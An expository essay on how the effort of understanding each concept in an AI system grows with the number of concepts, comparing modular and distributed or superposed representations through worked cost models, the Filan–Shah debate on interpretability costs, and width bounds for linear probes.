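# How the cost of understanding one concept grows with the number of concepts, in modular and in distributed systems

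## Concepts, codes and the parts of the cost

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how the network uses it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, and training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network's outputs are good enough. Since nobody writes the knowledge in by hand, researchers don't know in advance where in the network to find it. A database is easier to understand because someone can find out what it holds about a London borough by reading the entry.

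A common claim is that as a system holds more concepts, the cost of understanding each one stays flat if the system keeps its knowledge in separate modules, and rises if concepts share neurons. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "share", "module" and "cost" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

A concept is a property of the input or of the world that a person can name and a system can use, such as "is a London borough". A feature is the system's internal variable for a concept. N is the number of concepts a system holds, and d, the width, is the number of neurons or dimensions in one layer. Features and concepts need not match one to one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) declined to define features as things people understand, because a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. The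 number of nameable concepts can therefore be lower than the number of features in the network.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe made up a small example of how neurons might represent objects, and Olah (2023) retells it in *Distributed Representations*. There are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours, and each neuron is either on or off.

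A local code uses one neuron for each item: a red-triangle neuron, a red-square neuron and so on, sixteen in all. It needs more neurons than the other codes, but it can represent any collection of items at once, such as a red circle together with a blue square. Unlike those codes, it also lets a neuron in the next layer respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles, just by adding up its inputs.

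A compositional code has eight neurons, four for colour and four for shape, and a red triangle switches on one of each. The code becomes ambiguous when two objects appear together. A red circle and a blue square switch on the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a blue circle and a red square.

A dense code needs only four neurons to represent 16 items, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Each item gets its own pattern, and no single neuron has a meaning on its own. In general, a weighted sum of the four neurons' activity does not identify "red" or "triangle" either.

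With 100 shapes and 100 colours, the local code needs 10,000 neurons, the compositional code 200 and the dense code 14. These counts are a poor measure of the work a person must do to understand each code, because the codes rank differently by how much there is to learn. In Thorpe's example, the local code has sixteen meanings to learn, and the compositional code has eight plus the rule that one colour goes with one shape. The dense code uses the fewest neurons but needs a codebook of sixteen patterns.

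Olah also warns that a working probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network itself uses it. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reads one concept from those activations. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code because it can add up the four neurons for red things, even though that code has no feature for red.

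### Two meanings of "distributed"

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the classic definition of a distributed representation: each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Both the eight-neuron and the four-neuron code fit this definition, but Olah argues that they use different strategies rather than differing only in how distributed they are. Composition describes an item by several independent features, while superposition stores more features than there are dimensions. The two strategies compete for the same limited space. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already complained that the terms "local" and "distributed" are easy to misread and describe neural codes poorly.

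In trained networks, activations vary continuously and a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, so superposition looks more like crowding directions into that space than like a codebook. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

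In the pentagon, neighbouring feature directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81, although none of those four features is present. These false readings are called interference. Setting negative values to zero removes the −0.81 readings but leaves the 0.31 readings as noise. The arrangement is worthwhile only because k, the number of features active on one input, is usually far smaller than N. Elhage and colleagues also give an exact test, in which a code is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. This is always the case when N exceeds d.

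### What makes a system modular

A system is modular if a person can understand each of its parts through a small number of stated connections to other parts. Wikidata, the public knowledge base behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, is a very clear example. WikiDP's *London Borough of Lewisham (Q215030)*, a copy of one Wikidata entry, lists more than twenty properties, many of them as pairs of codes. The property P31, "instance of", has the value Q211690, which the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Local authority type* (2022) lists as the code for "London Borough". This pair of codes records that Lewisham is a London borough. Wikidata had more than 123 million entities in October 2026, and someone reading about Lewisham can ignore nearly all of them.

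For neural networks, the usual definitions are based on the connections between neurons. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes functional subunits with sparse connections between them. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) defines a group as neurons with dense connections to each other and few to neurons outside, so ideally the table of connection strengths consists of separate blocks along its diagonal.

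Some networks are built from named modules. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that assembles a new network for each question about a picture. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" it uses five modules. `attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` each produce a heat map of where such things are, `re-attend[above]` shifts the circle map upwards, a combining module keeps the overlap with the red map, and `measure[is]` outputs whether anything is left. On the paper's dataset of simple shapes, eight modules gave 164 different layouts, so a reader who has learned the eight modules can follow 164 procedures. But a separate recurrent network also reads the question and influences the answer, for instance by making "brown" a likely answer about a bear's colour, so understanding every module doesn't fully explain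 the system's answers.

Dividing a system into separate parts does not make it modular either. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that designers typically tune the routing to balance the load, with little regard for meaning. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two models with 128 experts each, one in the standard way and one in which all tokens of a document had to draw on a shared pool of experts. They then kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject and removed the rest. The standard model lost about 10 percentage points on subject tests and the other lost about 1, so only the second had parts that worked without the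 others.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a stricter test on a single large model. Of six apparent families of experts, only the Arabic one still qualified as a module when tested on a second body of text, with more than one metric and a conservative statistical threshold. The Spanish family failed because it shared experts with the Arabic one. Being able to run a part alone is a weaker condition than being able to understand it alone, so even the *EMO* result meets only part of the definition.

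### Modules hidden by a rotation

A system can be both modular and distributed. Hinton and colleagues placed their distributed patterns inside modules. In their example, one group of units represents whoever does the liking and another represents whatever is liked, so "chimpanzees like onions" puts the chimpanzee pattern in the first group and the onion pattern in the second. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In a system like that, the cost of understanding a concept might grow with the number of concepts in its own module rather than with N.

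Computations can also be spread across every neuron and still be separable. For example, two independent computations might have results a and b, with one neuron outputting a − b and another outputting a + b. Apart from scale, this is a 45-degree rotation of the arrangement in which each computation has its own neuron. Both neurons take part in both computations, so switching off either one damages both. But adding the two outputs gives 2a, and subtracting the first from the second gives 2b. Erasing activity along the "sum" direction therefore removes a and leaves b intact, while erasing it along the "difference" direction does the reverse.

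Neuroscientists call that pair of results a double dissociation, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use it as their test of modularity. They distinguish three levels. At the first, computations occupy separate neurons. At the second, they separate only after a rotation. At the third, they separate only after a more general linear map, which allows directions that are not at right angles but limits how much the space is distorted. They find cases of the second and third kind in trained networks that look thoroughly mixed when examined neuron by neuron.

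Sharing neurons does not by itself raise the cost per concept. If a rotation restores the modules, it has to be found only once, and the system can then be read like a modular one. Superposition is harder. If two neurons carry three computations, no rotation can give each computation its own axis, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. The claim that the cost rises is best taken as a claim about superposition.

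### Finding, labelling, tracing, checking

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of reverse-engineering a network into decomposing it, describing the components and validating the descriptions. Explaining what activates a component and explaining what happens once it is active are different jobs, so it helps to divide the work into four parts: finding the concept, labelling it, tracing its connections and checking the account.

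In Wikidata, finding the concept "is a London borough" means typing a name into a search box. The concept already has a label. Tracing it means following its links, and checking it means looking at the cited reference or asking a local authority.

To find a known concept in a language model, such as London boroughs, a researcher can collect examples of text about it and about other things, and train a probe to tell them apart. This takes new examples for each new concept. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can instead train a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network that turns a layer's activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activations from the few that are not. Each position in the list has its own direction, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature. According to Sharkey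 and colleagues, the dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, so training takes a lot of compute, but one training run yields many candidate features.

The candidate directions have no names, so a person or another AI model looks at the texts that activate each one most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Hinton and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that a pattern lacks the "handle" for a name that a local unit gives the theorist. They also warned that the ease of naming a unit can be deceptive, because the label explains little if a whole pattern of interacting influences produces the behavior.

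Tracing means finding which earlier features switch this one on and which later ones it affects. In a language model, this takes further analysis after the dictionary is finished, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as often labour-intensive or computationally heavy. Checking might mean suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model stops treating Lewisham as a borough while still getting Leeds right. If the check fails, the researcher goes back to the labelling or even to the dictionary, and repeats some of the earlier work.

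### The total, the average and the next concept

These costs fit into one formula:

T(N) = F(N) + Σ cᵢ(N), with i running from 1 to N.

T(N) is the total cost of understanding a system with N concepts. F(N) is the fixed cost of work done once for the whole system, such as training a sparse autoencoder or finding a rotation. This cost is called fixed because all concepts share it, though a larger system may well need a larger dictionary. cᵢ(N) is the additional cost of finding, labelling, tracing and checking concept i after the shared work is done.

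The average cost is T(N)/N. The marginal cost of the Nth concept is T(N) − T(N − 1), which includes any growth in F, the new concept's own cost, and any extra work it causes on the N − 1 concepts already there. A new Wikidata entry for a village in Peru adds nothing to the cost of understanding Lewisham, but a new feature added to a crowded layer may shift the directions of other features and add interference to their readings, so that finished accounts of them have to be rechecked.

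Average and marginal cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose the fixed cost is 100 hours, the first concept takes 1 hour, the second takes 2, and the Nth takes N.

| N | Total hours | Average | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 23.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 155 | 15.5 | 10 |
| 14 | 205 | 14.6 | 14 |
| 20 | 310 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 920 | 23.0 | 40 |

Between 5 and 10 concepts, the average cost falls by a third while the marginal cost doubles. The average keeps falling until it equals the marginal cost, at about 14 concepts, and then rises. A team that calculated only the average at N = 5 and N = 10 would conclude that concepts become easier to understand with scale, even though each one had cost more than the one before. Most published figures are averages of this kind, and if F is large enough, they can keep falling over a wide range of N.

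Nobody can add exactly one concept to a trained network, such as a language model, and leave the rest unchanged, so in practice researchers have to estimate the marginal cost by comparing whole systems of different sizes.

### What can stand in for effort

Effort usually means a person's time and attention, and few projects record them for each concept. Researchers report other quantities, each of which covers only some of the four parts of the cost.

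| Quantity | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | All four parts, if someone keeps a log | Differences in skill and tools, and how strict the check was |
| Computation | Training a dictionary, automated labelling | The reading and judging that people do afterwards |
| Data | The examples needed to find a feature or fit a probe | Labelling and tracing |
| Circuit size | How much there is to trace for one behaviour | Whether each unit in the circuit means anything to a reader |
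| Proof length | How much a formal check requires | Whether anyone understands more after reading it |

A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. A smaller circuit is not always easier to understand, since ten neurons that each respond to several unrelated things may take longer to explain than fifty that each do one job. Proof length can mislead in a similar way, because a computer can check a proof that no person could read.

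No known theorem directly bounds human effort. The proved results concern neurons, parameters, data and computation, and they apply only partly to human effort. If finding a concept requires a billion examples, those examples must be processed, however clever the labelling. But machines may do all of that processing, and the person's work may still take only an afternoon.

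## Arguments for constant, linear and exponential cost

No theorem establishes how human effort grows, so people argue from assumptions about how much of a system a reader has to consider at once. Suppose a reader needs *a* hours to understand a concept on its own, plus *b* hours for each of the *D* other concepts that bear on it, for a total of *a* + *bD* hours. The argument for constant cost assumes that *D* stays bounded as the number of concepts, *N*, grows, while the argument for linear cost assumes that *D* grows in proportion to *N*. The argument for exponential cost applies to a system that nobody has yet separated into concepts.

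| Argument | Assumption | Cost per concept | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | A concept has at most D neighbours, however large N is | a + bD | Proportional to N |
| Linear | Any concept may affect any other | a + b(N − 1) | Roughly proportional to N² |
| Exponential | The reader has to go through every pattern that N on-off features can form | Proportional to 2ᴺ/N | Proportional to 2ᴺ |

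The word "linear" causes some confusion because writers often use it to describe the total cost. If the total grows linearly with the number of concepts, the cost per concept is constant.

### Few neighbours

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic case for a small D. It calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation in the outside walls, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperature differences between cubicles in the same room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon's diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms. Treating every pair of cubicles separately would mean considering 28 heat flows, but grouping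 the cubicles by room leaves seven flows within rooms and three between rooms.

Simon thought this structure is a large part of why people can understand complex systems at all. Someone studying how two nations interact doesn't need to study how each citizen of one interacts with each citizen of the other. He generalised the idea into an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected with most others, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all possible interactions.

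Simon gave no formula for effort, and near-decomposability doesn't by itself keep D constant, because a building with more rooms also has more flows between rooms. D stays small only if the rooms form larger groups in turn. In another of Simon's examples, a watchmaker called Hora builds a watch of 1,000 parts. Ten parts make a subassembly, ten subassemblies make a larger one, and ten of those make the watch. Simon used the watch to explain how complex things can come together quickly, but it also shows how the number of things a reader must consider grows. Someone who wants to know what one part does for the whole watch has to consider nine other pieces at each of three levels, so 27 instead of 999. For a watch with a million parts, there would be six levels and 54 pieces. The cost per part therefore rises with the logarithm of N, unless the reader stops at the first subassembly.

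A designer can choose D in software. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. One design follows the flowchart, with a module for each step, and the modules work directly on shared tables. If the programmers decide to stop packing characters four to a memory word, they have to change every module. In the other design, each module hides one design decision. Only the line-storage module contains the packing method, so it is the only module they have to change. The other modules call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word in line five.

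To understand the output module in the flowchart design, a reader also has to understand something of the alphabetizer, the shifter and the input module, because the tables make sense only in light of how those modules work. Parnas concluded that this design can be understood only as a whole and that this is not true of the information-hiding design. He called his conclusion about the information-hiding design a "subjective judgment", and he had no measurement of how effort grows with size, since the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. He did suggest that flowcharts were a useful guide for systems of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 instructions but not for larger ones. Keeping D small takes deliberate work, and Parnas admitted that even his preferred design revealed more than it needed to, because it fixed an order for the shifted lines that no other module required.

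He also noted that the two designs could produce identical running code. They differ in the descriptions that people use to read and change the program, so D is partly a property of the description. A trained neural network comes only as running code, and nobody has written a description of it that people could use in this way.

### When every pair may matter

Now suppose the number of neighbours has no limit. As an invented example, let a be 1 hour, b be 0.01 hours (36 seconds) and D be 10.

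| N | Hours per concept, at most 10 neighbours | Total | Hours per concept, every pair matters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 110 | 2.0 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1,100 | 11 | 10,990 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 110,000 | 1,001 | 100 million |

At 2,000 working hours a year, understanding the largest modular system would take 55 person-years, and understanding a fully connected system of the same size would take about 50,000. At 100 concepts, however, the difference is less than an hour per concept, and variation between readers could easily hide it in a small study.

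The marginal cost grows faster than the average cost. Going from 999 to 1,000 concepts in the fully connected system takes about 21 hours. About 11 of those hours are spent understanding the new concept, and the rest are spent revisiting the other 999 for 36 seconds each.

The linear argument assumes that concepts can interact, that the reader can't rule out whole groups of pairs at once, and that each remaining pair takes separate work. Superposition makes some interference unavoidable, but it doesn't force every feature to interfere with every other. In the tiny network of Elhage and colleagues, when four features formed two opposite pairs, each interfered with only one other. When five features formed a pentagon, each interfered with all four others. The change in arrangement raised D from 1 to N − 1, although there was only one more feature.

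Even where every pair of concepts interferes, a reader may not have to study each pair. In what Simon called nearly decomposable systems, each part's long-run behavior depends on the others "in only an aggregate way". If thousands of small interferences add up to something like random noise, the reader can measure the noise once and allow for it, and the term b(N − 1) becomes a constant. This shortcut is risky when a particular interference matters, for instance when a rare feature causes a false reading in the situation that someone wants to check.

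### Exponentially many patterns

Olah considers it critical to decompose a network's representations into independent features, because the volume of the activation space grows exponentially while the number of features grows only linearly. For example, 30 on-off neurons have about a billion possible activation patterns. A reader who could not break these patterns into parts would have to learn what each pattern does. If the neurons carry 30 independent features, the reader only has to learn those 30 and can work out the meaning of any pattern from them.

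Simon had used a similar contrast to explain how people solve problems. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 attempts. A list of independent features similarly lets someone interpret a network one feature at a time.

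The growth is exponential in the number of neurons, which is not always the number of concepts. Olah points out that m bits can hold only m features if the features can combine freely, but exponentially many items if no two ever appear together. With 30 neurons, the codebook for the second kind of code could have about a billion entries, but that is still one entry per item. If instead 30 features combine freely and the reader doesn't know what they are, the reader has to study about a billion patterns to understand 30 concepts, so the effort per concept grows exponentially.

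Olah's argument makes a strong case for decomposition, but it has some gaps as an estimate of effort. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 302 digits, but few of them ever occur if only a few features are active at once. There are about 166 million ways to choose three active features, which is still far too many to read. The linear count also holds only if the features are independent in their effects as well as in their appearance. If a later layer treats a red circle in some way that doesn't follow from how it treats red things and circles, the reader needs an extra entry for that combination. Finally, the count doesn't include the effort of finding the features.

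### The price of understanding one image classifier

The best-known argument about how much effort understanding actually requires took place in 2020, in the comments on Daniel Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*. Filan, an AI researcher, wanted developers to understand a trained network mechanistically before deploying it, that is, to know how its internal structure produces its behaviour on any input. They could then decline to deploy a dangerous network. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley and the main writer of the weekly Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the research was useful but thought the plan would require too much effort.

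Shah didn't think he understood a laptop mechanistically after years of training in computer science, even though people design laptops to be understandable and have written plenty of teaching material about them. In the best case, where a network is modular, he expected the difficulty of understanding it to rise linearly with its complexity, so people might keep up by scaling their effort at the same rate as the model. He thought faster growth was more likely, because he didn't expect human-readable modules to be easy to identify even in a network that has them.

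Filan replied that this seemed basically right, and that he was therefore researching how to make networks modular and how to find their modules. Shah answered that even if this research worked out perfectly and the scaling was linear, a network that people understood might still cost 100 times as much as one they didn't, which he called prohibitively expensive. Filan agreed that 100 times was probably too expensive but suspected that the real ratio was lower. Shah admitted that he had no basis for the figure, then used existing work to estimate a much higher one. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. People had spent around ten person-years understanding one image classifier, which at $250,000 per person-year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

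He listed some reasons to lower the ratio. Counting the researchers' time as part of the training cost would lower it by at most a factor of two, as would counting the search for good training settings. Counting data collection might lower it by a factor of ten. With all three reductions in full, the ratio is still 1,250. Filan objected that the first team had learned a lot about what to look for, which would make later efforts cheaper, and Shah had already granted this in his opening comment. A good part of the $2.5 million was therefore a fixed cost of inventing the methods. The estimate also covers only one network, so it doesn't show how the cost grows.

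Filan pointed out that the compute needed for training also grows as models get larger. He used a paper on scaling laws for language models, in which the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as C^−0.05 when the computing budget C is the only limit and as P^−0.08 when the number of parameters P is the only limit. Filan set the two expressions equal, which makes C proportional to P^1.6. He said it was not at all obvious that this step was valid, but Shah found the result reasonable.

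If the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the total cost of understanding grows with an exponent of 1 under the constant argument and 2 under the linear one. The training-cost exponent of 1.6 falls between them. A tenfold increase in parameters makes training about 40 times as expensive. If the cost per concept is constant, understanding becomes 10 times as expensive, and its ratio to the training cost falls by a factor of four. If every pair of concepts matters, understanding becomes 100 times as expensive, and the ratio rises by a factor of 2.5. Filan's reply therefore helps only if modularity works, and even then the ratio falls slowly. Starting from a ratio of 50,000, the network would have to grow almost 70-million-fold before training cost as much as understanding.

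Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the exponent in 2022. They found that developers get the most out of a computing budget by increasing the training data in proportion to the parameters, which makes training compute grow roughly as P². At that rate, the ratio would stay constant even for the fully connected system, but at 50,000 it would still be very high.

Filan and Shah also disagreed about how complete the understanding has to be. Filan argued that nobody needs to know every gate in a laptop. People can understand the intermediate parts almost completely and treat the remaining errors as a uniform random failure rate, and he expected something similar to work for neural networks. If a module didn't quite match a person's account of it, developers could retrain the module until it did. Shah guessed that this wouldn't work very well, because he suspected that all abstractions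 leak.

He was more optimistic about having developers train small modules, understand them, and build larger ones out of them. He agreed that this could make a network as transparent as a laptop is to its manufacturer, but expected it to be much less competitive than training everything at once. Training everything at once and then looking for the modules seemed to him more like studying a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day". Parnas's small D came from decisions that designers made before anyone wrote the code, so it is stronger evidence for building a network from modules than for looking for modules in a trained one.

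### Whether the number of neighbours stays small

Shah remarked in passing that he would measure difficulty by parameters rather than neurons, since a neuron with more inputs is probably harder to understand. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so D at the level of neurons grows with the width. D can stay bounded only if most of those connections don't matter, or if another description of the network has fewer connections.

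Another commenter quoted the computer engineer Wei Dai, who doubted that such a description would help. Dai guessed that a human-level AI rewritten as pseudocode would have "so many modules with so many interactions between them" that no team could understand it. Such a system has modules, but its D is too large for them to make it understandable. Filan thought it plausible that training could steer a network towards something simpler, partly because few people had tried.

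Few writers have directly compared modular systems with neural networks on this point. Nina, a researcher, comes close in a LessWrong post from the day of joining Anthropic. Nina argues that a Python file is easier to understand than a compiled binary because it has short functions, reusable pieces, sensible names and a moderate number of layers. Being text is not enough, since minified JavaScript is also text and is hard to read. Nina expects that people can rewrite trained networks as smaller, more modular graphs. The rewriting could in theory be as hard as breaking a cipher, but Nina doubts that ordinary training produces such cases. The post gives no growth rate, so it supports the premise of the argument for constant cost without testing it.

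It is also unclear whether human-made systems keep D small. In a blog post on software complexity, Konrad Hinsen observes that Simon's architecture is uncommon in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it. Builders of large rule-based systems have seen dependencies accumulate as they added rules. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on social theory, calls Simon's picture of society significantly incomplete because it leaves out the ideas of complex adaptive systems research. Simon himself reported an exception in economics, where most prices depend mainly on a few other prices and quantities, but consumption is strongly linked to most of the economy.

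A few hubs like consumption raise the average time per concept only modestly. Suppose the modular system with 100,000 concepts also has ten hubs, each connected to everything. A hub takes about 1,001 hours to understand, half a working year. Every other concept gains ten neighbours and takes 1.2 hours instead of 1.1, so the average across all concepts, including hubs, is about 1.3 hours. Slow growth in D is tolerable too. If D grew as the square root of N, a concept would have about 316 neighbours at N = 100,000 and would take 4.2 hours, compared with 1,001 in the fully connected case. Modularity therefore keeps its practical advantage even if its premise fails to some extent, although the time per concept would no longer be flat.

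Simon also saw a selection effect in his own evidence. If important systems exist that are complex but not hierarchic, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, so the systems people do understand would look nearly decomposable even if many other systems were not. He thought evolution gave an independent reason to expect hierarchy, because systems with stable intermediate parts evolve much faster than systems without them, but he conceded that this might not be the full explanation.

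Philosophers have given a more general reason to doubt that D stays small. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued for holism, the view that we test beliefs against evidence together and not one at a time. If someone in Lewisham gets a council tax bill from a different borough, the boundary may have moved, the bill may have gone to the wrong address, or Lewisham may no longer exist as a borough. Which of these the person believes depends on a great many of their other beliefs.

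Jerry Fodor applied it to the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that perception is modular. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. He thought that deciding what to believe is not modular, because any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other, and even botany could in principle bear on astronomy. He concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

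Simon's empty world and Fodor's global mind are partly compatible. Any fact might be relevant to a decision, even though only a few are relevant on a given occasion. D is then small for a reader who wants to explain one decision. But the relevant facts may be different each time, so a reader who wants to predict what the system will do in new situations has to allow for any fact that might be relevant, and D could grow with N.

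Holism also affects some parts of the cost more than others. A reader can find the statement that Lewisham is a London borough, and know what it means, without deciding whether it is true. But the reader needs the rest of the system's knowledge to trace what the system would conclude if the statement turned out to be false. Fodor didn't think the meaning of a concept depends on all the others, and he and Ernest Lepore criticised the arguments for that view in *Holism* (1992). If they were right, the work of finding and labelling a concept could stay small as N grows, while the work of tracing its consequences increases.

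## How many concepts a layer can hold, and the cost of reading one

A reader can treat thousands of small interferences as noise only if the layer is wide enough to keep that noise small. Theorems published since 2024 give the width a layer needs to hold N readable concepts and the number of parameters a network needs to compute them. Width also determines how much arithmetic it takes to read a concept with an existing probe, which is one part of the work of understanding that concept.

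### Where interference comes from

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe a layer's activations as a sum. Each concept j has a direction aⱼ, and when the concept is active at strength zⱼ, it contributes zⱼaⱼ to the activations. A linear probe for concept i is a list of d weights, bᵢ. The reader multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the results, which gives

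reading of concept i = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over the other active concepts j.

The inner product ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is computed by the same multiplying and adding, using the probe bᵢ and the direction aⱼ. Ideally it is 1 for the probe's own concept and 0 for all others. The sum is the interference, and it has at most k terms because inactive concepts add nothing.

A linear probe can read one concept without interference from another even if their directions aren't at right angles. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6). The probe (1, −4/3) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 5/3) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Garg and colleagues use a similar pair to separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that a network stores concepts as directions, and that linear probes can read them.

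When N exceeds d, no choice of directions and probes removes all the interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if every probe reads its own concept at exactly 1, the average squared inner product between probes and other concepts' directions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). For five concepts in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.375, and the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found has exactly this average.

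Once the number of concepts, N, is much larger than the number of dimensions, d, the minimum typical interference between two concepts hardly depends on N. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the minimum (measured as a root mean square) is 0.0153 with 100,000 concepts and 0.0156 with a million, and it never rises above 1/64, or about 0.0156. Adding a concept therefore doesn't have to make the existing pairs interfere much more. The difficulty arises when several concepts are active at once, because their interferences add up.

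### The width that works for every input

How wide the layer must be depends on how the reader decodes it. Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a small number of weighted sums. Its classic result, by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others in 2006, is that a width of O(k log(N/k)) is enough to recover any k active concepts exactly. The O means "at most a constant times". The decoder picks the combination of concepts with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed activations. This procedure is nonlinear and uses the directions of all N concepts, even if the reader wants to know about only one.

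Garg and colleagues study the case where each concept has its own fixed linear probe, which they call linear compressed sensing. They prove that a width of O(k² log N) is enough to keep every reading within a fixed tolerance ε of its true value, and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary.

To prove that O(k² log N) is enough, they give each concept a random direction, with each coordinate set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, and use the direction itself as the probe. The inner product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its size exceeds a limit μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, but this chance shrinks exponentially with d, so a width of about (4/μ²) ln N is enough for some choice of directions to keep the size of every inner product below μ. They then set μ = ε/k,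 so that at most k interferences add up to less than ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every other arrangement, including those in which probes and directions differ. The proof uses the N × N table of inner products between probes and directions. The table's diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. Noga Alon showed in 2003 that if the rank of such a table is too low, some off-diagonal entry must be large. So if a layer is too narrow, at least one pair of concepts interferes by more than ε/k.

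One such pair may not cause a wrong reading, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's result to every group of N/(4k + 1) concepts. With a million concepts and k = 10, every group of about 24,000 contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network of points must have, then implies that some probe picks up at least 2k other concepts this strongly. At least k of those change the reading in the same direction. If k of these are active and no other concepts are, the probe gives a reading larger than ε for a concept that is absent.

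Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't remove this limit. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for on-off concepts when the reader only checks whether each weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A single neuron in the next layer does much the same calculation, so the bound also applies when the network itself reads the concepts.

### The width that works for typical inputs

The lower bound relies on one unlucky combination of active concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates the width needed when nobody picks the combination to cause trouble. The set of active concepts is fixed, and the directions are random. If the activations contain no other noise, all N readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

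d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

For a fixed tolerance and failure rate, this is O(k log N), with k in place of k², because random interferences partly cancel. Each has a typical size of 1/√d, so k of them add up to about √(k/d). If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about k/√d.

Both results hold because the active concepts are chosen at different points. Vompa's calculation fixes them before drawing the directions. The worst-case analysis starts with known directions, then searches for a set of concepts that gives a wrong reading. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten concepts from a million, so even if 99% of these sets give accurate readings, more than 10⁵¹ do not.

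The table compares the formulas for k = 10, with natural logarithms and without their constants.

| Guarantee | Width | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear decoding, every input | k ln(N/k) | 115 | 184 |
| Linear probes, typical inputs | k ln N | 138 | 207 |
| Linear probes, every input: necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(N/k) | 500 | 800 |
| Linear probes, every input: sufficient | k² ln N | 1,380 | 2,070 |
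| Local code | N | 1 million | 1 billion |

The missing constants differ from row to row, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. In the first four rows, a thousandfold increase in N increases the width by 50% to 60%. Doubling k from 10 to 20 quadruples k² ln N. The width therefore depends much more on how many concepts are active at once than on the total number the system represents.

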